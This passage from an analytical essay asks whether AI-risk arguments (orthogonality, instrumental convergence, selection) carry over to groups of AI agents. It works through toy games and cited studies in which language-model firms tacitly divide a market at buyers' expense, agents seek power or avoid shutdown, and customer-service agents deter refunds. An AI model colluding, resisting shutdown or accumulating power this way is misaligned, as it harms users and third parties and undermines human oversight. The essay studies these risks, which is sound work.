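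A bargaining coalition has consistent preferences to the extent that its agreements are binding. If its contracts are reliable, it has good reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, and in the ideal case it becomes a single maximizer. Without reliable contracts, it is more like a committee whose members each have a veto. Outsiders can't drain its resources through trades that every member must approve, but it can fail to reach a decision, and it has no settled view on questions its members never negotiated. Such a coalition might act as one agent on matters its deals cover and as several agents on everything else.

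The coherence premise fails for a competitive population as a whole. Its members may each be highly coherent, and profit-seeking traders will tend to remove obvious inconsistencies in prices, but nothing gives the population a single ranking of outcomes. The population can still move steadily in some direction, as the customer-service agents did when they got better at talking people out of refunds. Predicting what it will do therefore has to start from the pressures on its members.

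## Orthogonality: whether a group's direction is independent of its members' goals

For a group of AI systems, the orthogonality premise is about the direction in which the group will change the world. Bostrom's thesis for a single agent is that its intelligence doesn't determine its goal. If we know a competent agent's goal, we can roughly predict how it will change the world, because it acts to achieve that goal.

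That last step can fail for a group, so there are two claims to separate. The first is that a group's competence does not determine its direction, since a very capable group of AI systems might cure diseases or empty the oceans of fish. The second is that the members' goals do not determine it either, so someone could know what every member wants and still not know what they will bring about together. The classic argument depends only on the first claim. The second matters to anyone who hopes to make a group safe by giving each system in it good goals.

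### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the classic argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The first premise concerns general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The second concerns only instrumental intelligence, the skill at finding means to an end, which is the sense Bostrom had in mind. Müller and Cannon accept each premise under its own sense of "intelligence", but the two premises then don't combine into a valid argument.

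They also try using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. People can question their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, might come to think it a waste of a life. A mind far more intelligent than ours could presumably question and change its goals too.

Suppose instead that both are about instrumental intelligence. Go programs already beat every human but threaten nobody, because they consider nothing outside the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, which requires an ability to step outside the task and consider what else is relevant. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a program with this ability would plan to kill everyone but never consider whether some things matter more than Go. They still think that badly designed or badly used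 instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing people is wrong, but it would judge any new goal by its present one, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom's goal-content integrity. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would therefore switch to protecting ecosystems only if the switch produced more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't.

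Häggström allows one large exception. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels it to act on them, the paperclip machine would probably give up its goal. He is sceptical, but he admits that his reply is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have such a fixed final goal. The reply works as a defence of the argument's logic but is much weaker as a prediction about the systems people will actually build, which may have goals as muddled as ours.

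### Who reflects on a group's goal

Both sides of the orthogonality dispute assume that something can reflect on the goal. In a directed team that is the orchestrator, and the dispute applies almost unchanged.

A member of a bargaining coalition can reflect on its own goal, but to change the joint plan it has to persuade its partners to renegotiate. The outcome may then depend more on bargaining power than on moral insight. In an example from Häggström, a deal changes even a final goal. A stronger AI orders a paperclip-maximizing machine to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. It threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find if the machine refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine agrees. The machine agrees because doing so results in more paperclips.

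A competitive population cannot reflect on its direction as a whole. One agent might conclude that the population is doing harm and stop contributing, but the others would carry on. So even if Müller and Cannon are right that intelligence tends to improve goals, a population whose members have better goals could still do harm. They could answer that wise members would notice the problem and agree on rules, as fishing nations agree on quotas. That seems right, but the members would need a way to make and enforce agreements, which would make them partly a coalition.

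In their dilemma, Müller and Cannon doubt that any intelligence is both general enough to threaten humanity and too narrow to reflect on its goals. A patchwork of specialists like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe might also be a counterexample. Each specialist could do its task without reflecting on the task's purpose, and the generality would come from how the specialists pass work to each other. The counterexample fails if an orchestrator has to judge which tasks matter, because that orchestrator would have the general intelligence Müller and Cannon have in mind.

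### Ten farms and one aquifer

A small game shows how faithful agents can make all their users worse off. Ten farms pump water from the same aquifer, and on each farm an AI agent decides how much to pump. If they all pump normally, each farm earns $500 a week. Heavy pumping brings a farm another $100 in crops. It also lowers the water table, which adds $30 to the electricity bill of all ten farms, including the one responsible. One farm's weekly earnings therefore look like this:

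| | Other nine pump normally | Other nine pump heavily |
|---|---|---|
| This farm pumps normally | $500 | $230 |
| This farm pumps heavily | $570 | $300 |

Heavy pumping earns a farm $70 more whatever the other farms do, so an agent that faithfully serves its own farmer will choose it. All ten agents do, and every farm ends up with $300 instead of $500. No agent malfunctioned or had draining the aquifer as a goal. Smarter agents would only reach the same result sooner, as long as each serves only one farm and has no way to make a deal with the others.

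Now suppose the local water authority charges $80 a week for heavy pumping. Heavy pumping would then leave a farm $10 worse off, so all ten agents pump normally and every farm earns $500. The agents and their goals are the same, but the group no longer drains the aquifer. Different goals can also lead to the same result. Without the fee, agents that wanted the largest harvest would drain the aquifer just as agents that wanted profit did.

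Members' goals still matter. If every agent counted the costs to all ten farms, it would hold back, because heavy pumping gains $100 and costs $300. But the game shows that the group's direction can't be inferred from its members' goals without knowing the rules they act under.

A partial coalition can help too. If four farms sign a binding deal to pump normally while the other six pump heavily, the four earn $320 each, more than the $300 they would earn if all ten pumped heavily. The six outsiders earn $420 each. The deal has to be binding because a farm that left it would earn $390.

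### Two firms that divided a market

Some experimental evidence suggests that groups of AI agents behave in ways that can't be inferred from their members' goals. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents browsed a feed of 48 news items, reshuffled each time, and endorsed the ones they chose. The agents picked almost entirely from the first few positions, and visible likes affected their choices only among those top items. Someone who controlled the ranking could therefore steer what the group promotes without changing any agent's goals. The full study is unpublished, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge.

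The same paper cites *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), which reports a market experiment. It uses a standard economic model called Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell products A and B. The price of each product is $100 minus half the total number of units on sale. In the main version, one firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm has the opposite costs.

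The agents play 50 rounds without knowing how many there will be. In each round they see quantities, prices, market shares and their own profits from up to 15 past rounds, along with notes they wrote to themselves earlier. They can't communicate, and their instructions are to maximize long-run profit. The original experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and a revised version covers six other models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

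The costs and the price formula determine what the firms stand to gain from dividing the market. Under ordinary competition, each firm makes both products and does the best it can in the current round, given what the other is producing. If they divide the market, each makes only its cheaper product and charges a monopoly price:

| | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73 | 60 |
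| Price | $63 | $70 |
| Profit per firm per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |
| Benefit to buyers (competition = 1) | 1 | 0.67 |

Consumer surplus measures the benefit to buyers as the gap between the most they would pay and what they do pay. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and consumer surplus fell to about 0.73 of its competitive level. Lin and colleagues report that agents did not re-enter a market after leaving it, even though re-entering would be profitable in the short run. With the figures above, a firm that sold 20 units of the other product would make an extra $200 that round. But if the rival retaliated and both returned to ordinary competition, each would lose $356 in every later round.

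The agents' instructions may have contributed to this result. Nobody told the agents to divide the market, but the instructions said that making very little of a product, or none, may be justified if it raises profit. Many of the models divided the market, while only a few cut production enough to hurt buyers. One Claude agent's notes show it considering a return to a market it had left. The difference in costs is probably not the main explanation, since GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were $49 and $50, a case in which competition would have split each product almost evenly.

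Unlike the farmers, the firms' owners benefited from this, at the buyers' expense. No one instructed the agents to divide the market, but an economist who knew that the agents sought profit and would meet repeatedly could have predicted it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that members' goals alone don't determine the group's direction, but not the stronger claim that the direction is independent of those goals.

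### Whether correcting the members corrects the group

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Institutional AI* that once a group of agents is in serious enough trouble, correcting individual agents will "no longer restore equilibrium". They call this threshold the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon. How close a group is to it depends on how the agents are connected, how hard their reasoning is to follow, and how far their working objectives have drifted apart.

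Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose this idea in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* without testing it. They describe their framework as conceptual and preliminary, and leave experiments for later. They suggest measuring, for example, how long an error takes to reach half the agents, but they don't say what value would put a group past the horizon.

The nearest thing to a test is a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*. In it, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) reran the two-firm market with newer models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in matching and mixed pairs. They ran it 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents faced no restrictions. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, a program watched the market for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of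 a round's profit, and finally suspension.

Severe market division appeared in 50% of the unrestricted runs, 44.4% of the runs with a written ban, and 5.6% of the runs with enforcement. With pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, the average level of collusion was higher under the ban than without it. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on similarity between two copies of one model.

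Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference through incentives. Enforcement deters collusion if *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability of getting caught, *S* is the expected penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The same reasoning applies to the aquifer, where an agent gains $70 from heavy pumping. An $80 fee deters this if the authority catches every offender, but if it catches only half, the fee has to be at least $140.

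This is a very limited test of the claim about correction. Nobody retrained the agents, and a sentence in a prompt is a weak correction, especially when the rest of the prompt still sets profit as the goal. Results from two firms are also weak evidence about a large network. The program issued fines for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the agents might have colluded in a subtler way that neither the program nor the researchers would detect.

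The aquifer example suggests a narrower version of the claim that is easier to defend. Correction can fail when it reaches only some of the agents and the rest profit from it. If someone corrects a single agent so that it always pumps normally, its farm drops from $300 to $230 while the other nine gain $30 each. The total improves, but the farmer with the corrected agent has a strong reason to replace it. Correcting all ten agents would work.

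### Whether current AI systems have arbitrary goals

All of this is compatible with members having ordinary goals. Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that current systems mostly do have ordinary goals. They point out that the classic argument usually goes beyond Bostrom's thesis and treats an AI system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for humans. But language models learn by imitating human text, so their goals should roughly resemble human ones, and in conversation they seem to. These models also don't appear to maximize anything.

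Their evidence is fairly thin, since it rests largely on how models come across in conversation. They acknowledge that the further training given to reasoning models could make the models' goals less like human ones again, because it rewards correct answers, for example in mathematics, however the model reaches them. Such training is closer to that of game-playing programs with strange strategies.

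Training can also produce a goal that is neither random nor intended. Pierucci and colleagues recount an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which agents learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI with human-like goals could still be dangerous, because humans have such goals too and competition for scarce resources drives them to crime and war. They focus mainly on competition between people and AI systems, and they propose giving capable systems some legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property, so that cooperation is more beneficial than force. As in the aquifer example, the danger they describe comes more from the situation the agents face than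 from the strangeness of their goals.

### How competition narrows the range of goals

Competition also limits a population's direction more than orthogonality suggests, because customers stop using agents whose aims earn them less money. Suppose the water authority charges nothing, and five of the ten farms have agents that care about the aquifer and pump normally. Those farms earn $350 a week and the other five earn $450. A farmer who notices may well switch to the kind of agent the richer neighbours use. The first to switch goes from $350 to $420 and costs each of the other farms $30. Once all five have switched, every farm earns $300, down from an average of $400 before the first switch.

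An agent that wants to protect the aquifer, or to count grains of sand, is still just as possible, but few farmers would keep one that did so at their expense. Orthogonality in its broad form therefore becomes a poorer guide to what a competitive population will do. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, describes something similar for a single AI system that revises its goal over time. Orthogonality suggests that the system could settle on almost any goal, and strong moral realism suggests that it could settle on only one, but it might also be able to settle on any of a limited set. A competitive population may resemble this intermediate case, except that customers' choices, rather than a system's own reflection, would limit the goals.

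This doesn't improve the group's direction. The agents that remain are the ones that serve their own farmers most single-mindedly, and all the farmers are poorer. As the range of aims narrows, the gap widens between what the agents want for their users and what they jointly bring about.

Competition does not eliminate every unusual goal. Customers judge an agent by what it does, so an agent with a bizarre final goal can stay in business if it does good work in the meantime. So can an agent whose odd preferences don't make it less useful to its user. Where competition is weak, even aims that do make an agent less useful may last for a long time.

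Competition can also defeat a rule that would work on agents that calculate their own payoffs. When five farms pump heavily and the $80 fee is back in place, those five earn $370 each and the other five still earn $350. A farmer who copies the richer neighbours will therefore switch to heavy pumping and end up with $340, $10 less than before. The fee deters a farmer who works out the consequences for their own farm, but it would have to exceed $100 to stop heavy pumping from spreading through copying.

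## Instrumental convergence when no one plans for the whole

Instrumental convergence is a claim about what a planner has reason to do, so it doesn't by itself predict that a group without a planner will gather resources and try to stay in operation. If such a group does accumulate power, the explanation has to lie in its members' reasons and in how their choices combine, since the group's direction can't simply be inferred from its members' goals.

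### From a goal to a reason for power

Suppose an AI system runs a vaccine warehouse, and its final goal is to have as many usable doses as possible at the end of the year. It can predict that a power cut would spoil the stock, and that more doses would expire if someone switched it off and nobody took over. It chooses the course of action that it expects to leave the most usable doses. This gives it reason to get a generator, seek a bigger budget and keep itself running, although none of these is part of its final goal. A system that ran a museum would pursue much the same things to serve a different final goal.

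In this example, a single system has the goal, makes the forecasts and controls the choice. A group of agents can split these roles. If one agent forecasts power cuts, another tries to keep spending low, and a third approves purchases by price, the warehouse may never get a generator, even though each agent does its job well.

### The theorem on keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, counting later rewards for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for a patient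 agent.

An agent's POWER in a state *s* (in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word) is:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R* is a randomly drawn reward function, *V*\* is the greatest total discounted reward an agent could expect to collect from *s* onwards, and E is the average over the draws. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In effect, POWER measures how well an agent could expect to do from *s* if it didn't yet know which reward function it would have.

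In the smallest interesting case, an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch leads to one end state, and the right branch lets the agent choose among three. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and its rewards for the four end states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each end state is equally likely to be its favourite, so it goes right with probability 3/4. If the left branch is shutdown and the right branch offers three things the agent could do while on, the agent would prefer to stay on under three quarters of random goals.

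The result doesn't depend on how the rewards are drawn. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward on the right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the larger branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one, and the agent can't reach either branch by another route. Then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. They also show that agents maximizing long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given state that they can never leave, and these models usually represent shutdown as such a state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's score.

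The theorem covers optimal policies in fully observed, finite worlds, but real systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues add that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. An action that leads to more POWER is also not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to more POWER than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time. POWER is an average, so a big advantage under some goals can raise it even if the other action is better under most goals.

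In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim is very predictive, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. One system among thousands of similar ones has little chance of that, although a group that acted as a unit might have a good one.

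### Ten agents at the same fork

The theorem is about one agent, but the fork can also illustrate what might happen with several. Suppose ten AI systems have to go the same way, and each has its own independent random rewards. Each prefers the right branch with probability 0.75. If they go right only when all ten agree, the probability is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Other rules give very different results:

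| How the group decides | Probability of taking the larger branch |
|---|---|
| One agent decides | 75% |
| Ten agents, who go right only if all agree | 6% |
| Ten agents, who go left only if all agree | over 99.99% |
| Eleven agents, by majority vote | 97% |
| Any number of agents with identical rewards | 75% |
| Any number of agents, by the highest total reward | 75% |

The decision rule and the correlation between the members' goals therefore matter as much as the goals themselves. If the left branch is shutdown, a group whose members must all approve staying on almost always shuts down, while a group whose members must all approve shutdown almost never does, even though the members' preference for survival is the same in both groups.

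The last row describes a coalition that has merged in the way Harsanyi's theorem allows, with each member's reward given equal weight. The members' rewards are independent, so their totals for the four end states are independent too, and the coalition behaves like a single agent with a random goal. The rewards of real AI systems would probably fall between independent and identical, since many of these systems are built on the same few models.

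The table also assumes that each agent votes for the branch containing its favourite end state. But if the group goes right, it still has to choose among three end states, and its members may disagree. If each agent expects that choice to be random, it compares its reward on the left with the average of its three rewards on the right, and either is equally likely to be higher. The probability that a majority of the eleven agents votes to go right then falls from 97% to 50%. An agent values extra options when it will get to choose among them, so members may want power for themselves without wanting it for the group.

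### Power when other agents respond

The agent at the fork is in a world that doesn't react to its plans, so the agent's best policy depends only on its rewards and the layout of the branches. When other agents are present, each agent's best policy also depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for Nash equilibria, of which a game can have several. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

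Suppose agents A and B run jobs for different companies on a shared cluster of chips. Each can return its idle chips to the pool or pay a fee to keep them reserved. Their hourly profits are:

| | B returns idle chips | B keeps idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| A returns idle chips | $8 each | A earns $1, B earns $7 |
| A keeps idle chips | A earns $7, B earns $1 | $3 each |

A and B each do better by returning their chips if the other returns its chips, and by keeping them if the other keeps its chips. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both agents share resources and one in which both hoard them, although their goals are the same in each. Which one they reach may depend on their past dealings or on whether they can talk to each other, so even someone who knew their goals and the payoffs couldn't be sure whether they would hoard.

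This also makes POWER harder to define for several agents, because the best reward an agent can achieve depends on what the others do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Stavrianos holds the others' strategies fixed and measures an agent's power as the reward it could expect if it responded as well as possible. He proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined power is at least that total and equals it exactly when they are in a Nash equilibrium.

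Rock-paper-scissors shows why. If the winner gets $1 and a draw gives each player 50 cents, the players always share $1. When both always choose rock, each gets 50 cents but could get $1 by switching to paper while the other kept choosing rock, so their combined power is $2. When both choose at random, neither can expect more than 50 cents whatever it does, so their combined power is $1. As players stop making mistakes, their opponents have less to exploit, until one player can gain power only if another loses it. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity.

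At the opposite extreme, all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos suspects that each then has as much power as if the others did exactly what it wanted, but that seems to need good coordination too. Suppose two robots each get $10 if both turn left, $5 if both turn right and nothing otherwise. Both turning right is an equilibrium, because neither robot gains by changing only its own move. Identical rewards also don't spread control evenly. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that agents trained only on a shared task can concentrate power so much that one member's failure or hostility could ruin the result for all of them.

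Most real situations lie between these extremes. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) explored one such case with two simulated agents in a 31-cell maze, where agent H represented a human and agent A a powerful AI system. H learned its policies first. The researchers then froze those policies and let A learn the best responses to them, because they assumed that AI learns much faster than people do. The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had any built-in interest in helping or harming the other.

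Even so, positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. For short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the correlation between their POWER across all positions was about −0.54, where −1 is complete opposition. When the researchers stopped the agents from sharing a cell, the correlation weakened to −0.45, because both agents did badly when next to each other and so had a common interest in keeping apart. For far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), the same rule increased the conflict, moving the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. A's POWER was now highest where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

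Harris had earlier found a possible reason for far-sighted agents to compete. In a maze with a single agent, a short-sighted agent had about equal POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted one had the most near the centre. If several far-sighted agents value the same few places, they may well compete for them. These worlds are tiny, and H never adapts to A, so the experiments show how conflict can arise between agents with unrelated goals, but not how often it would.

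An AI system has most reason to overpower the agents that could get in its way. *lower stakes alignment scenario*, a post on Turner's website, argues that an AI system confined to a separate half of the universe would have no instrumental reason to seek power over people in ours. In a crowded market, the nearest obstacles may be other AI systems that compete for the same chips and customers and adapt just as quickly. AI systems might therefore seek power against each other more than against people. People could still lose out, since they own much of what the systems would be competing for and can switch some of the systems off. In the maze, when the two agents could share a cell, A's POWER hardly depended on where H was, but H had less POWER when A was well placed.

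### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that any of this mathematics supports the catastrophic conclusion. He separates three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will pursue power. The classic argument needs the third, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

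His first objection to Turner's theorem is that it concerns the wrong claim. An agent that keeps its options open and avoids shutdown need not want to disempower anyone. It may even have reason not to, since Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, has argued that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The best reply is that the theorem is only one step in the argument. An agent that resists shutdown is already in conflict with people who want to shut it down, and further arguments about resources and capabilities are needed to show that this conflict would lead to disempowerment.

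A group of AI systems may be able to cause a catastrophe without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If ten thousand systems each took 0.01% of a country's farmland, together they would take all of it, even though none had an ambitious goal. But Thorstad could reply that modest ambitions are easier to stop and that people would have time to notice.

Thorstad also argues that if the danger comes from counting options, it is easy to remove. The single shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, such as states in which it counts different sheep. If the fork had 97 such states on the left and three on the right, an agent with independent random rewards would go left 97% of the time. By the theorem's logic, most agents should therefore enter Dreamland. If that seems absurd because sophisticated agents would regard all the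 Dreamland states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

Defenders of the theorem can accept that raw counting fails and appeal instead to the goals people actually give AI systems. A company pays for a system that fills orders or treats patients, and a system in Dreamland does neither. For goals about the outside world, Dreamland is no better than shutdown. This is a good reply, but it relies on an assumption about which goals systems will have rather than on a fact about most reward functions. Thorstad's general point is that the argument needs more of these substantive assumptions.

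His last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about how that agent will behave. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was ever likely to become one. Training might likewise reliably give AI systems decent goals, however many bad goals are possible. As evidence that language models understand morality, he reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine curing cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up its research. Turner has since made a related criticism of this kind of work. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying goals, because rewards in training only change a system's internal workings.

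Turner and colleagues had already conceded that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The CoinRun agents, which ignored the coin once it had moved, show that training can produce goals the designers didn't intend. What a model says about a hypothetical case is also weak evidence of what it would do in a long task. The number of systems matters too. If each of 100 independently trained systems had a 1% chance of acquiring power-seeking goals, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. The others might contain it, unless selection made power-seeking traits more common.

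In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad complains that these models make AI wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see why it shouldn't. This resembles Müller and Cannon's dilemma, and Häggström's answer to them, that a system can understand a moral reason without being motivated by it, also applies here.

### Tendencies without opportunism

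In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Katja Grace argues that a system can have a goal, in the sense that it tends to bring about an outcome, without taking every opportunity to promote that outcome. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees but does nothing to get a better boiler, whereas a perfect maximizer of time spent at 68 degrees might upgrade the house, fund research and eventually build a mining empire.

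Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a goal without maximizing a utility function. Weak pseudo-agents don't look for new ways to achieve the goal or try to make themselves more consistent. She imagines a household robot made of a vast number of "if this, then that" rules, which tidies reliably but has no rule that would lead it to seek money or rewrite itself. More sophisticated systems could be similar. One might make strategic plans for Walmart roughly as a good executive does, without considering mind control as a way to sell more groceries.

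The usual reply is that economic pressure pushes towards stronger agency, because a company would rather state an objective and let the system work out the strategy than pay a person to supply each step. Grace agrees, but sees a counter-pressure, since customers don't want side effects and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. She is also unsure that incoherent systems would become coherent by correcting themselves. A system might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it then decided that oranges and pears were equally good, its preferences would still form a cycle.

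In one of the worlds Grace sketches, most demand is for systems that transform inputs without trying to bring anything about. That forecast already looks dated, because Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents are meant to achieve goals. But her distinction doesn't depend on the forecast, because an agent can carry out a long project competently and still ignore drastic means of finishing it.

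A competitive population is something like a weak pseudo-agent, even if its members are strong agents. The customer-service agents got better at avoiding refunds, but nothing in the population was looking for other ways to prevent refunds everywhere. The population is therefore less dangerous than a planner with the same tendency, because it won't devise a strategy against whoever tries to stop it, though the tendency can still do a lot of damage where it spreads.

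### Who pays for power that everyone shares

Suppose 20 vendors sell such agents, and a proposed consumer-protection law would cost each of them $1 million. A lobbying campaign that would certainly defeat the law costs $5 million. A directed team running all 20 businesses would pay for the campaign to save $20 million, but a vendor acting alone would not spend $5 million to save $1 million. Each vendor has a reason to want the group to be more powerful, but not enough reason to pay for that power alone.

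A coalition could solve the problem. If ten vendors signed a binding agreement to contribute $500,000 each, every signer would come out $500,000 ahead, and the ten that stayed out would save $1 million each without paying anything. Because a vendor does better by staying out if the campaign goes ahead anyway, the coalition may never form. It is more likely to form if each signature takes effect only once enough others have signed.

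The size of the members also matters. If one vendor had 30% of the market and bore 30% of the $20 million cost, the law would cost it $6 million. It would then pay for the whole campaign itself, and its rivals would benefit for free. A population can therefore gain political power that serves all its members without a joint plan, if one member is large enough to want that power for its own reasons.

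## Selection among competing AI systems as a substitute for planning

A planner tries to survive and gather resources because it expects both to help with its goal. Selection can make the same behaviour common in a population even if none of its members plan.

Suppose an office uses AI agents to run its projects, and every Friday evening a script deletes the agents that have no open tasks. Because of an odd phrase in their instructions, a few agents always split their last task in two and leave half of it for Monday. These agents survive more Fridays than the rest. Staff who need a new agent copy the instructions of one that is still running, so the odd phrase spreads. After a few months, most of the agents have something left to do every Friday. They appear to be avoiding deletion, but none of them has any information about the script.

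Resource-gathering can spread in the same way. If agents that ask for larger budgets finish more projects, and managers copy the instructions of the agents that finish the most, the average request will grow. Unlike a planner, which can act on what it expects to work, selection only spreads behavior that has already worked.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: members of a population differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive or reproduce more than others. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three.

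AI agents vary today because businesses give them different instructions, tools and further training. The underlying models vary less, since many agents run on the same few. According to a theorem by Ronald Fisher that Hendrycks cites, a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation, so selection would have no effect on a population of identical copies.

Inheritance is easier to establish. Software can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its prompts almost perfectly. Hendrycks adds that the condition requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, AI systems can also inherit acquired traits, as if a blacksmith's children were born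 with strong arms.

AI products also survive at different rates, because customers renew some and drop others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer became slow and insecure, its users left for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome. But Internet Explorer also had an advantage for years because Microsoft stopped people from removing it. A product that lasts because of luck or its owner's power isn't being selected for its own traits.

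AI systems therefore meet all three conditions, at least weakly. Boudry and Friederich accept this in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), but they reply that the conditions are only a minimum and that very different processes can meet them to different degrees. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places populations along several scales, such as how accurately members copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features. Most computer viruses, for example, multiply at different rates but don't mutate.

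AI development differs from typical evolution in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so lines of descent mix, and engineers make large changes whose effects they can partly predict. Boudry and Friederich think that the more that intelligent designers direct the changes, the less the process resembles evolution in the wild.

### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how selection and deliberate change combine. It splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts:

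Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × *d*) / *w̄*

*z* measures how much of the trait a member has. *w* is the number of copies the member leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it survives, and *d* is the average change in the trait from the member to those copies. A bar and E both mark an average over the population, and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov, is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The first term is therefore the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying.

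Suppose half of all customer-service agents talk 20% of customers out of a refund and the other half talk 40% out of one, for an average of 30%. Shops keep and copy the tougher agents more often, so each tougher agent leaves 1.1 copies on average and each milder one leaves 0.9. The covariance is 0.01, and the average rises to 31%. If the vendors also adjust every copy to lower its rate by two percentage points, the second term is −0.02 and the average falls to 29%, even though selection still favours the tougher agents.

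If nobody makes such adjustments, a small advantage compounds. For example, a variant might start at 1% of a population and grow 5% faster per generation than the rest. Its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99, is multiplied by 1.05 each generation, and reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.05 generations, or about 94. Halfway through, after 47 generations, the variant still makes up only about 9% of the population, so people could easily overlook it.

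If customers choose new agents once a month, 94 generations take nearly eight years. If a program replaces agents every hour, they take four days. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that copying is accurate. If everything else instead grows 5% faster than the variant, the variant's share falls from 50% to 1% in 94 generations.

### A market for arithmetic

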